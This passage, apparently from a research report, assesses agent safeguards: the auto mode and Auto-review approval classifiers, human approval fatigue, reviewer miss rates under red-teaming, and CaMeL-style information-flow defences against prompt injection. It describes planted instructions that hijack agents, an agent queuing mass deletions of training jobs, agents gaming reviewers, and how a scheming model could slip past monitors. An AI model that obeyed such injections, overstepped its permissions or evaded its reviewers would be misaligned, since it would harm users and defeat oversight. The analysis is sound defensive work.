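The scores for runtime overhead are the least certain, because Wiesen gives no figures for how much the sandbox slows commands. The delays he describes are in setup. Anthropic classes its comparable sandbox as low-latency, in contrast to a full virtual machine, which takes time to start. The sandbox applies fixed rules, so it needs no model calls.

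The Windows case fits the hypothesis well. OpenAI wrote substantial new code where Codex starts a command, but it did not have to redesign the agent or retrain the model. The comparison with macOS is more informative because the sandbox's limits are nearly the same and only the operating system differs. Codex had a sandbox on macOS from the first day but still had none on Windows five months later. The work needed to build one is the obvious explanation for the delay, though OpenAI also released its desktop app on the Mac first and may have given Mac users priority.

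Packaging lowers the first score much more than the others. GitLab didn't have to write a sandbox, but it still had to deal with blocked connections, problems with temporary files and a list of websites that each customer would choose differently. If that pattern holds, sandboxes for agents will soon be easy to install almost everywhere, and deployers will differ in how strictly they set the rules and whether they keep them up to date.

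## Claude Code and Codex: a second model takes over approval

With early coding agents, the developer usually decided whether to let an agent do something its sandbox did not allow. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each built a second model that can make most of these decisions, and Claude Code has used its second model by default since August.

### Approval fatigue

In its manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most actions that change files, run commands or use the network. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) put the figure at 93% in March. Anthropic attributes the high rate largely to approval fatigue, in which people approve prompts without reading them because there are so many.

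The approval rate alone can't prove that. Most commands that a coding agent runs are harmless, so a careful reader would approve most of them too, and OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of requests. The settings people choose are better evidence. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses the permission checks. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance, and many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users have a rule that allows any command and another 43% have one that allows anything run through an interpreter such as Python, but it doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. The two kinds of rule are nearly equivalent, since a Python script can do almost anything the user can.

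OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that a sizable minority allowed every command beginning with the word "python". One person's settings always let Codex start another copy of itself with the checks off.

Some approval prompts don't give even an attentive user enough information to judge a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without showing what it would do to the user's files. A few reports involved both. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking request to run a setup script also approves whatever code the script contains.

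*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working rather than growing trust in the agent. A harness that learned its rules from past approvals would therefore learn partly from approvals given without much thought.

Sandboxing reduces how often an agent has to ask for approval. Anthropic reported an 84% cut in prompts, but a developer who used to see 100 a day would still have to review 16. Those would mostly concern actions outside the sandbox, where a careless approval matters more.

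### Auto mode: a check before the action

Claude Code's answer is auto mode, which sends most consequential actions to a classifier, a model that sorts them into "allow" and "block". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes what happens to each action in the version of March 2026:

1. The harness allows tools that can only read or search, and anything that the user's own narrow rules permit. It sets aside very broad rules, such as one for all Python commands, while auto mode is on.
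2. It allows edits to files inside the project folder, because the developer can review them later through version control.
3. It sends everything else to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.
4. The classifier gives a quick yes-or-no answer, under an instruction to block when in doubt. If the answer is to allow, the action runs.
5. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier considers the same action again, this time reasoning step by step, and the harness follows the second answer.
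6. If that answer is also to block, the harness returns the reason to the agent and tells it to look for a safer way, without trying to get round the block.

After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If it is running unattended, auto mode fails closed by ending the process.

The classifier gets only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's own explanations so that they cannot sway the classifier's decision. It also removes tool results, since a web page or file might contain planted instructions. But without this information, if the agent cancels a computing job that the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at spotting actions that went too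 far. Showing it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses but led it to block things the user had plainly asked for.

The agent reads web pages and files, so a separate probe scans tool output for prompt injections. If it finds a likely one, the harness adds a warning before passing the text to the agent. The classifier also checks tasks that the agent delegates to subagents (helper agents it starts), both at handoff and when the results come back. Without the first check, the subagent's reviewer would treat the agent's instructions as the user's.

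More than 20 default rules list what to block, such as mass deletion, sending internal data outside, turning off logs, or skipping a safety check on shared systems. The approving model mainly has to decide whether the user authorised the action. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a project. The agent prepared to delete the copies on the shared server, though the user may have meant only those on their own machine. A fixed rule could only ban or permit all such deletions, regardless of what the user had asked for.

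Anthropic has since given the classifier more information. The harness now gives it details of the unsaved work at risk when a command could discard any, and whether the destination is public or private when the agent is about to publish code. The classifier should now never approve sending secrets to an outside service, even if the user asks. Users who want to do that must run the command themselves or leave auto mode. The harness also has fixed rules. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, rules that deny an action apply in every mode, including the one that bypasses the other checks.

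### Auto-review: an agent at the sandbox boundary

Codex already had a sandbox on every system, so OpenAI could limit review to actions that would go outside it. When the agent requests an escalation, such as permission to contact a blocked website or write outside the permitted folders, Codex sends the request to a separate reviewer agent instead of stopping for the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", and the sandbox's limits do not change.

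The reviewer gets more information than Anthropic's classifier. It receives a shortened record of the conversation, including the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks, though it seldom does. In April 2026 it ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking at low reasoning effort.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
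| Actions reviewed | Most tool calls, except reading and edits inside the project | Only requests to go beyond the sandbox |
| Sandbox | Optional | Always there |
| What the reviewer gets | User's messages and tool calls | The same, plus the agent's visible messages and tool results |
| After a denial | Agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way | The same |
| After repeated denials | Back to manual approval at 3 in a row or 20 in a session | The current turn ends at 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

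OpenAI published a snapshot of 10,000 actions to illustrate how this works inside the company. The sandbox handled 9,280 without review. The reviewer took the other 720, approved 713 and denied seven. After four denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Under manual approval, people would have had to answer all 720 requests. Trębacz and colleagues say interruptions fell about 200-fold overall, but caution that the ratios depend on the work and on how the sandbox is set up.

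The snapshot also helps explain why people tire of approval prompts. Somebody answering the 720 requests by hand would have approved roughly a hundred for each one the reviewer refused. Staying alert for something that rare is hard, especially when each prompt also delays the person's own work.

The four safer continuations resemble action resampling, except that the agent learns why the reviewer refused. That usually helps an honest agent. OpenAI also watches for agents that try to game the reviewer, and ends the turn after repeated denials partly to make this less likely. A user who disagrees with a denial can approve one retry of that action. The reviewer checks the retry too, and can refuse again if the company's policy doesn't let users override it.

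OpenAI advises customers who see too many reviews to adjust the sandbox first, for example by adding a scratch folder the agent often needs. Teaching the reviewer to approve a stream of routine requests instead would reproduce the problem with human reviewers, who tend to approve such requests without checking them.

### The study of 1,053 testers

The most striking evidence for replacing human approval comes from an experiment Anthropic commissioned. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they believed was a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, and the vendor recorded only whether the tester approved it.

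The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. Auto mode's classifier, given the same commands, blocked 89%. Anthropic's published counts are enough to reconstruct how the two sets of decisions overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Sending every command to both the classifier and the testers would have caught 943, only six more than the classifier caught alone. The testers refused about 5% of the commands the classifier missed, compared with 15% of the rest, so they were a poor backstop for it.

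The results show fatigue. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) finds by modelling that if every question tires the reviewer a little, a system that requests approval for more actions can be less safe than one that requests it for fewer. The paper did not test people, but Anthropic's study found the kind of decline that the paper's argument requires.

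Even so, 17% at the start of a session is very low, and fatigue from earlier prompts cannot explain most of that. The testers had no code or customers of their own to lose and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. Developers guarding their own production database would probably do better, though nobody has measured by how much. The study also used clearly dangerous commands, and recognizing those is easier for a classifier than judging whether a vague request authorizes a risky step. Anthropic published no false alarm rate for the same sessions and had a commercial interest in the result.

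People were much more careful in an independent study under different conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying access to an airport lounge or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

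Much of the difference from 13.6% must come from the set-up. Yan's participants read plain descriptions instead of shell commands, made only 18 decisions, and saw something questionable in more than a third of them. Her results suggest that people can supervise agents reasonably well when the questions are few and easy to understand, but a coding agent's prompts are usually numerous and hard to understand.

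Yan also tested two ways of asking for approval less often. In one, a model approved eight routine actions and passed on the other ten, including all seven that went too far. Participants then approved 46% of those seven, which undid much of the benefit of the model's correct warnings. Auto mode and Auto-review avoid this by returning a denial to the agent and involving the user only if the agent cannot find another way.

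In the other variant, participants first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They set 81% of these rules to "ask", which put off the decision, and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions when asked. Overall, only about 40% of the excessive actions were blocked. Letting users set the rules gave the weakest protection of the three designs, even though people in all three groups felt they had a high degree of control.

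### How often the reviewers fail

When Anthropic and OpenAI introduced their reviewers, each company published error rates for its own. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent evaluation of auto mode, carried out in April. *Red-teaming auto mode* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a pilot that Apollo, a British AI safety testing company, ran with Anthropic.

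| Cases | Who ran the test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode: 52 real actions that went too far | Anthropic | 17% |
| Auto mode: 1,000 invented data leaks | Anthropic | 5.7% |
| Auto mode: deliberately ambiguous tasks | Ji and colleagues | 81% |
| Auto mode: attacks inserted into real sessions, after fixes | Apollo Research | 7% |
| Auto-review: invented actions that go too far | OpenAI | 9.7% |
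| Auto-review: invented prompt injections of three kinds | OpenAI | 0.7% |

Results range from under 1% to 81%, mainly because the cases differ, so no single figure describes how reliable these reviewers are.

Anthropic calls its 17% "the honest number" because the cases came from its employees' real work. There were only 52, so the true rate for such cases could easily be between about 9% and 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed.

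The two checks together wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. The quick check alone would have blocked 8.5%, which would have made the product tiresome to use. The slower check removed most of these false alarms but also let through some dangerous actions that the quick check had stopped, raising the miss rate on the 52 real cases from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic thus accepted more missed dangers in exchange for fewer interruptions. Szekeres and colleagues described a similar priority in memory protections, where false alarms were unacceptable in production.

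If each reviewed action has a 0.4% chance of a false alarm, a session with 100 such actions has about a one in three chance of at least one. The agent's ability to try another way matters because a wrong denial then leads only to one more attempt. If the reviewer ended the session each time, users would soon abandon it.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised it. For example, a user had asked the agent to tidy up a proposed code change, and the classifier took this as consent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

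Ji and colleagues tested this weak point with 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted targets or the acceptable risk were not. They judged 253 actions that changed something. Over a third of those actions never reached the classifier, because auto mode exempts edits inside the project. Among those that did, the classifier missed 70% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocked 32% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues stress that their tasks differ from ordinary traffic and that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. They also tested an early version, and two careful people might disagree about what the user had allowed in such tasks. Still, the result suggests that the classifier relies heavily on clear instructions from the user.

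The Apollo pilot lasted two weeks and was partly meant to work out how to run such tests. Apollo shared a set of attacks that had got through, and Anthropic improved the classifier, mostly by giving it more information about its surroundings. Apollo then retested it, including on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. On those, auto mode caught about half of what it had missed before and newly missed about 2% of what it had caught. The fall in misses from 12% to 7% covers both sets, so it includes attacks Anthropic had been able to study. Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the rate for real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find failures. The announcement gives no false alarm rate for the improved version, so it is hard to know whether false alarms increased as misses fell.

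OpenAI's figures come mostly from invented cases, because really dangerous actions are too rare in its own traffic. The 0.7% miss rate covers three kinds of prompt injection. When OpenAI included destructive deletions and data tampering, the miss rate rose to 9.8%, though Trębacz and colleagues say most of the additional misses were not serious and their researchers often agreed with the reviewer. On the hard version of MonitoringBench, a collection of test sessions for monitors, the reviewer rejected at least one action in 96.1% of sessions. If the test put every action to the reviewer, as OpenAI's description suggests, the result is weaker evidence of how the reviewer performs in Codex, where it sees only escalation requests.

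To measure false alarms, OpenAI took requests that its staff had approved and found that the reviewer also approved 99.1% of them. But if people often approve requests without reading them, some of those approvals were mistakes, and a good reviewer would not agree with all of them.

Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to compare the two products on prompt injection in July 2026. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under Auto-review. The Claude result is weak evidence for auto mode itself, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against recent Claude models even with the checks bypassed, which left the classifier almost nothing to stop. The OpenAI figures are more informative about outside protection. Without the sandbox and reviewer, 19.03% of attempts succeeded, so together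 they stopped roughly 70% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, though the test cannot separate their contributions. The test also left out the safeguards in each company's own browser tools, and OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

Evidence from ordinary use is consistent with this but less conclusive. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. However, users chose their own modes and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions.

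Together, the tests support using auto mode and Auto-review in place of the approval that busy people give in practice. They don't show that either reviews actions as well as a careful expert. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### From preview to default in five months

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as a preview for its Team plan. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026) notes that an administrator had to approve it first. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented it as a safer alternative to turning off all permission checks, but advised people to use it in an isolated environment. OpenAI released Auto-review in late April. In May, Anthropic extended auto mode to its Pro plan for individuals.

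On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the individual and Team plans. People who had set a different default kept it. Larger companies and customers who reach Claude through cloud providers got more time, but by November auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists the exceptions that still start in manual mode, including unattended scripts and a configuration for American health data.

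That is slower than OpenSSH, which took three months from announcement to default, and much faster than Chrome's Site Isolation. The harness already stopped and waited for a person to answer yes or no, so Anthropic and OpenAI could replace the person with a model without retraining the agent or changing its tools.

Both companies also had a commercial reason to hurry, because an agent that stops for approval every few minutes cannot work overnight. Anthropic says that auto mode users on its business plans submit about 25% more code changes than others, though developers who hand long tasks to agents may have been more productive to begin with. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode because constant prompts were leading its engineers to turn off the checks altogether. Since then, auto mode has denied at least one action in about one in ten of Gusto's sessions.

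Each review costs extra because it requires a call to a model. During the preview, Anthropic expected reviews to add slightly to cost and delay, and customers paid for the additional text that the classifier processed. On 7 August, a week before the default changed, Anthropic stopped charging for this text on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans and said it planned to do the same elsewhere. Customers have a reason to turn off a protection that adds to their bill, and Anthropic could remove that reason by absorbing the expense, as Google did with the engineering behind Site Isolation.

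Companies still have a list to maintain. By default, the classifier trusts only the project the agent is working on and the servers that already hold copies of it. Anthropic tells organisations to list their other code repositories, storage and web domains, because auto mode may otherwise block routine work such as sending code to the company's own server. This list should be easier to maintain than a list of permitted commands, since a company adds servers less often than its developers need new commands. Garner Health, which made auto mode the default for all 550 employees, says it no longer depends on hand-written command lists.

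On the five-part scale, both products score low to medium for code changed and low for running cost. They score low for broken compatibility, based on Anthropic's and OpenAI's own false alarm rates, but would score higher for people who give vague instructions. Rule upkeep is low for individuals and medium for companies. The vendors do most of the work, and Anthropic now also pays for the review on several plans. These scores are close to those for the Codex sandbox on macOS, and lower than one might expect when a second model has to run.

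### Mistakes, outsiders and the model itself

Anthropic names four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. The agent may be overeager, pursuing the user's goal by means the user would not accept. It may misjudge what an action affects. An outsider may have hijacked it through prompt injection. Or it may be pursuing a goal of its own, though Anthropic said in March 2026 that it was not seeing this in practice.

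Anthropic tuned its classifier for overeager actions and honest mistakes because it had real examples of both. In one long session inside the company, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of containers and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors, but the classifier stopped it. An overeager or mistaken agent isn't hiding anything, so its actions look as dangerous as they are, and past cases are a fair guide to future ones.

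Outsiders are harder to guard against because they adapt to the defence. Removing tool results from the classifier's input helps, since an attacker's text then can't directly influence the classifier. But performance against past attacks is only limited evidence of performance against future ones, so the held-out part of Apollo's retest is more informative than the rest.

The tests are much less informative if the model itself is the problem. Trębacz and colleagues write that nobody should treat Auto-review as protection against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its intentions. Such a model could make a request look harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox, which Auto-review does not check. They recommend adding other kinds of monitoring, including reading the model's reasoning. Anthropic is more hopeful about auto mode, arguing that blocking a dangerous action works whatever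 the motive. That is true of actions that look dangerous, but tests on honest mistakes cannot show how often a classifier would catch a model that was trying to avoid looking dangerous.

Anthropic has begun to collect evidence closer to this problem. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) report that they used auto mode in tests of whether agents reach outside deliberately weakened sandboxes, and tuned it on the results.

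These products meet only half of the definition of trusted monitoring. A model reviews the agent's actions and can stop them, but neither company argues in its published account that the reviewer is a trusted model. In March 2026, auto mode's classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also one of the two models available as the agent. When people chose it, the same model was both agent and reviewer, which is untrusted monitoring unless its deployers already had grounds to trust it as an agent.

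The same product can therefore protect adequately against mistakes but only weakly against a scheming model. To catch mistakes, the reviewer only needs to judge well usually and have no stake in finishing the task. Trębacz and colleagues separate the two roles because an agent under pressure to finish tends to treat an approval step as one more obstacle. Separate calls to one model can meet these requirements, but they can't rule out a fault that training has put into both the agent and the reviewer.

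Auto-review skipped 93% of the actions in OpenAI's snapshot, and auto mode skips edits inside the project. This is sensible for mistakes, because the sandbox or version control limits the damage. But *Let the Agent Do It?* found that agents can stay within their permissions and still do more than the user asked. Someone worried about the model itself would want at least a lightweight check on the skipped actions, even if it only recorded them for later. Anthropic divides the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. A reviewer mainly reduces the likelihood, while a sandbox limits the damage even when the reviewer is wrong, so auto mode depends more on the classifier's judgement when there is no sandbox.

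Market pressure may widen the gap between these products and trusted monitoring. OpenAI found that more powerful models were better at both spotting risk and working out what the user wanted. Vendors competing to reduce false alarms and missed dangers will therefore tend to choose more capable reviewers, although it is usually easier to justify trusting a weaker model as a monitor. Vendors could use both, since the harness can already hold an action for review and continue after a refusal. Adding a weaker but better understood model to the review step would take far less engineering than building that step did. However, it would cause more delay and more false alarms, and most users would see no benefit in their daily work.

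## CaMeL: separating the planner from the model that reads untrusted data

Auto mode and Auto-review don't change the agent, so the same model still reads text written by strangers and decides what to do next. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, gives these two jobs to different models. Like OpenSSH's privilege separation, it limits the harm that the part handling hostile input can do. Developers have to rebuild the agent to use CaMeL, but they don't have to retrain the models.

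### One model acts and the other reads

Willison proposed this split two years earlier in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between them. If the quarantined model summarises an email, the controller stores the summary under a name such as `$VAR2` and gives the privileged model only that name. The privileged model can then have the controller show the summary to the user, but never reads it.

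Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". He expected it to make assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that let untrusted text reach the privileged model would waste the effort.

It also had a gap, which Debenedetti and colleagues point out in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, the paper that introduced CaMeL. Willison (2025) goes through their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. Text planted in the notes cannot add a step, because the privileged model never reads them. But the quarantined model has to find Bob's address there, and the planted text might get it to return the attacker's address. The assistant would then carry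 out the steps the user wanted but send the document to the attacker.

### One request, step by step

CaMeL closes this gap by keeping track of where each value came from. It would handle the request about Bob like this:

1. The privileged model, or planner, gets the user's words and nothing else. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
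3. When the program needs Bob's address, the interpreter gives the notes to the quarantined model, which must answer with an email address. The worst it can do is return a wrong one.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and the people who may read it. The address came out of the notes, so it inherits their tag.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter applies the rule for that tool. The rule might allow an address that the user already trusts, and refer any other to the user.

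In outline, the planner's program is:

```
notes    = find_meeting_notes()
address  = ask_reader("Bob's email address", notes)
name     = ask_reader("the document Bob wanted", notes)
document = fetch_file(name)
send_email(to = address, attach = document)
```

The rules are small Python functions. Each one receives the proposed call, its arguments and their tags, and returns a decision to allow or deny the call, with a reason (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*).

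Security researchers call this approach information-flow control, and it dates from the 1970s. When tags are combined, the result usually keeps only the readers that all the inputs share. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered email. Priya has emailed Alex some sales figures, and Marco, who is not yet allowed to know them, has emailed to ask about them. A reply that draws on both emails has the readers {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent may not send it to Marco without approval. The example involves no attacker, so the same check also catches an agent's mistakes.

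Combining tags this way can remove readers but never add any, so restrictions accumulate during a task. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, argue that this leaves many agents stuck once they have read something untrusted. The problem is worst for an ordinary agent, whose tag has to cover the whole conversation because nobody can tell which part influenced the next action. CaMeL tags each value separately, so one suspicious email need not affect an unrelated calendar entry, but developers have to rebuild the agent to use it.

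### What the design guarantees

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control over an agent's steps from control over the data those steps use. Separating the planner from the model that reads untrusted data is enough to secure the steps. The planner finishes its program before any model opens the notes, so nothing in them can add a tool call, however persuasive it is. This assurance is much firmer than one based on a classifier's error rate.

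CaMeL protects data only as well as its tags and rules allow. If the user asks the agent to pay whatever bill is in a file, and somebody has swapped the file, the agent may pay the wrong person. CaMeL's designers treat that case as outside its scope. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) notes that CaMeL does not inspect the agent's final answer, so a summary could pass a planted instruction to the user. CaMeL also trusts the user's request, which may include text pasted from elsewhere.

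There is also no proof that CaMeL's tracking is complete. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found gaps through which private information could leak.

All of this protects against outsiders. If the planner had a hidden aim, it could write a harmful program, and only the rules on each tool could stop it. CaMeL could still help, because the complete plan exists before anything happens. A person or a trusted model could review it as a whole, whereas auto mode's classifier has to judge one action at a time. The plan would not include the values that the quarantined model fills in later, so individual actions would still need to be checked.

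### Results on AgentDojo

Most of the measurements come from AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark in which agents do office and banking tasks in simulated applications that contain text planted to divert them. In mid-2025, Tallam and Miller, who work at a security start-up, put CaMeL's completion rate at 67%.

Later reruns of parts of the benchmark were less favourable. Garby and colleagues tried the 16 banking tasks three times each. With its rules on, CaMeL completed 18 of the 48 attempts, about half as many as with the rules off, and the result was the same for both models they tried. On the tasks in Slack, a workplace chat application, it completed seven of 21 with the rules on. These two groups may be unusually hard for CaMeL, since the 67% figure covers the whole benchmark, but halving the number of completed tasks would make it impractical for most products.

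The banking results also show what the separate planner and the rules each contribute. Garby and colleagues paired each task with nine attacks, for 144 combinations. In 97, the attack needs a step that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, so separating the planner is generally enough to stop it. In the other 47, the plan contains steps the attacker could use. Even there, CaMeL with its rules off resisted 138 of 141 attacks on one model. With the rules on, it resisted every attack in the runs that finished.

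On these figures, the rules stopped a handful of attacks but lost half the tasks. The figures probably understate the rules' value, because AgentDojo is older than CaMeL and its attacks were not designed to defeat it. An attacker who knew about the split would have more reason to target the data. Still, a developer who wanted most of the benefit while losing fewer tasks could reasonably start with the split and add rules only for the most dangerous tools.

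Performance suffers on tasks in which untrusted data has to determine an important action. For example, three of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and act on what it finds. TypeGuard, another design with similar rules, completed 15 of the 21 Slack tasks with the rules off and eight with them on. Its developers observed that many of the tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit". Better engineering cannot recover those tasks, because the user is asking for something the rules forbid.

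CaMeL also takes more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) compares how much text several defences process, and CaMeL processed the most. On the median task, it needed 2.82 times as much input and 2.73 times as much output as an unprotected agent. In tests under attack, *AttriGuard* (2026) found CaMeL roughly ten to a hundred times slower than an unprotected agent.

### Why it is near the costly end

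CaMeL replaces an agent's usual loop, in which each result shapes the next step, with a plan made in advance. Developers have to supply the interpreter and the second model, teach the planner to write suitable programs, tag every source of data, and write and maintain a rule for every tool. Tallam and Miller expect a large organisation with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules, and CaMeL's designers list the work of writing and maintaining rules as a limitation.

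Coding agents would be especially hard to convert. They decide what to change after running a test and reading the error message, which isn't available when the planner writes the plan.

Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through screenshots and mouse clicks. The planner could not see the screen, so it had to write a branch in advance for everything that might appear there, such as a request to accept cookies.

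| Average plan | AgentDojo | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 52 | 213 |
| Tool calls | 5 | 41 |
| Branches | 4 | 40 |

About half of each computer-use plan consisted of fallbacks that never ran. The team reports that making this work took as much engineering as building earlier computer-use agents.

The paper's main result is that the protected agent kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance when allowed five attempts at each task. An unprotected agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 109 automatically graded tasks. The protected version solved 31 of these (28%) on the first attempt and 62 (57%) at least once in five attempts. Someone would have to pick out the successful attempt, which is harder in real work than in a benchmark with an answer key.

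This version also left out the rules about data. A rule can check whether an email is going to a trusted address, but whether a click is safe depends on what is on the screen. The system therefore protected the agent's steps but not its data, and the team found that a misleading page could still send the agent down the wrong branch of its own plan.

On the five-part scale, CaMeL scores high for code changed, broken compatibility and upkeep of rules, and medium to high for running cost. The work falls first on the agent's developer, then on whoever writes the rules for each tool and the users who answer the remaining questions. CaMeL is a counterexample to the simple form of the hypothesis, because it leaves training unchanged but still requires something close to a rewrite. Chrome's Site Isolation also took a lot of code, but Google could do nearly all of that work alone, whereas an agent's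 tools come from many companies and each tool needs its own rule.

### Attempts to make it cheaper

Researchers have tried to reduce almost every part of this burden. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025) offers simpler restricted designs and applies them to ten example applications, from a basic computer assistant to a software engineering agent. A developer whose agent does one narrow job may not need all of CaMeL.

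Garby and colleagues tried to recover the tasks lost under CaMeL's rules. In their programming language for agents, a plan can include an explicit step that marks one piece of untrusted data as trusted, and the planner has to write that step before any model reads the data. Their agent completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its rules on, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had told the agent to follow payment instructions in a file. They also gave a computer-checked proof that the language tracks data correctly for every program written in it. The new step is the weak point, because a planner could mistakenly mark far too much data as trusted.

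In CaMeLoT, Nikolaou and colleagues reduce wasted work by checking the plan before it runs. If a company requires approval before an agent cuts a computer off from the network, CaMeL would detect a missing approval only on reaching that step, after running all the earlier ones. CaMeLoT finds the problem in the plan and tells the planner which path breaks the rule, so that the planner can try again. The check will also reject some safe plans, because it covers sequences of steps that would never occur.

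Kravchenko and colleagues' system, APPA, avoids the permanent split by having an ordinary agent start a temporary copy of itself to read anything suspicious. The copy can return only an answer in a fixed form, which keeps the main conversation clean. Developers can also label their tools gradually. APPA treats output from an unlabelled tool as "unknown" and blocks it only if a later rule depends on the missing label and nothing can supply it. In the team's own tests, agents completed 64% to 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs.

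*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) models teams of agents and finds that confining sensitive tools to particular agents reduces the loss of useful work. Using more agents also limits how far restrictions spread, but the number of connections to monitor can grow with the square of the number of agents.

### What reached products

Microsoft has taken the idea furthest. Its researchers described a related system, FIDES, in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, and in May 2026 the company added it to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) demonstrates FIDES on an agent that sorts bug reports. An attacker plants an instruction in a public report to read a file of secrets and post the contents as a comment. FIDES lets the agent read the file but then treats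 the agent's context as private, and the rule for public comments blocks the post.

To add FIDES, developers write a short configuration and label their own data sources. By default, a quarantined model then reads untrusted text, and the main model gets only a reference to it. But FIDES is experimental, and developers have to opt in. It also treats the output of any unlabelled tool as trusted and public, so it fails open when a developer forgets a label, whereas APPA would fail closed. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should reverse this default.

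GitHub's command-line coding agent, Copilot CLI, has an experimental version behind a hidden setting. It covers only selected tools from GitHub's own server. To connect another server through Microsoft's labelling software, a developer has to specify the format of each tool's results, write a function to label them and choose or write a rule.

Google, where CaMeL was invented, chose a simpler design for Chrome, which isolates a reviewer from untrusted text but leaves the planner exposed. Parker (2025) introduces this reviewer, the User Alignment Critic, in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*. It is a second model partly inspired by CaMeL and by Willison's two-model pattern. Chrome's planner reads web pages, so planted text can still sway it. The critic gets a description of each proposed action without the page's text, and can veto the action. Berschadski (2026), in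 *Future Mode Part 2*, lists the critic among the protections for auto browse, the feature that carries out tasks in Chrome.

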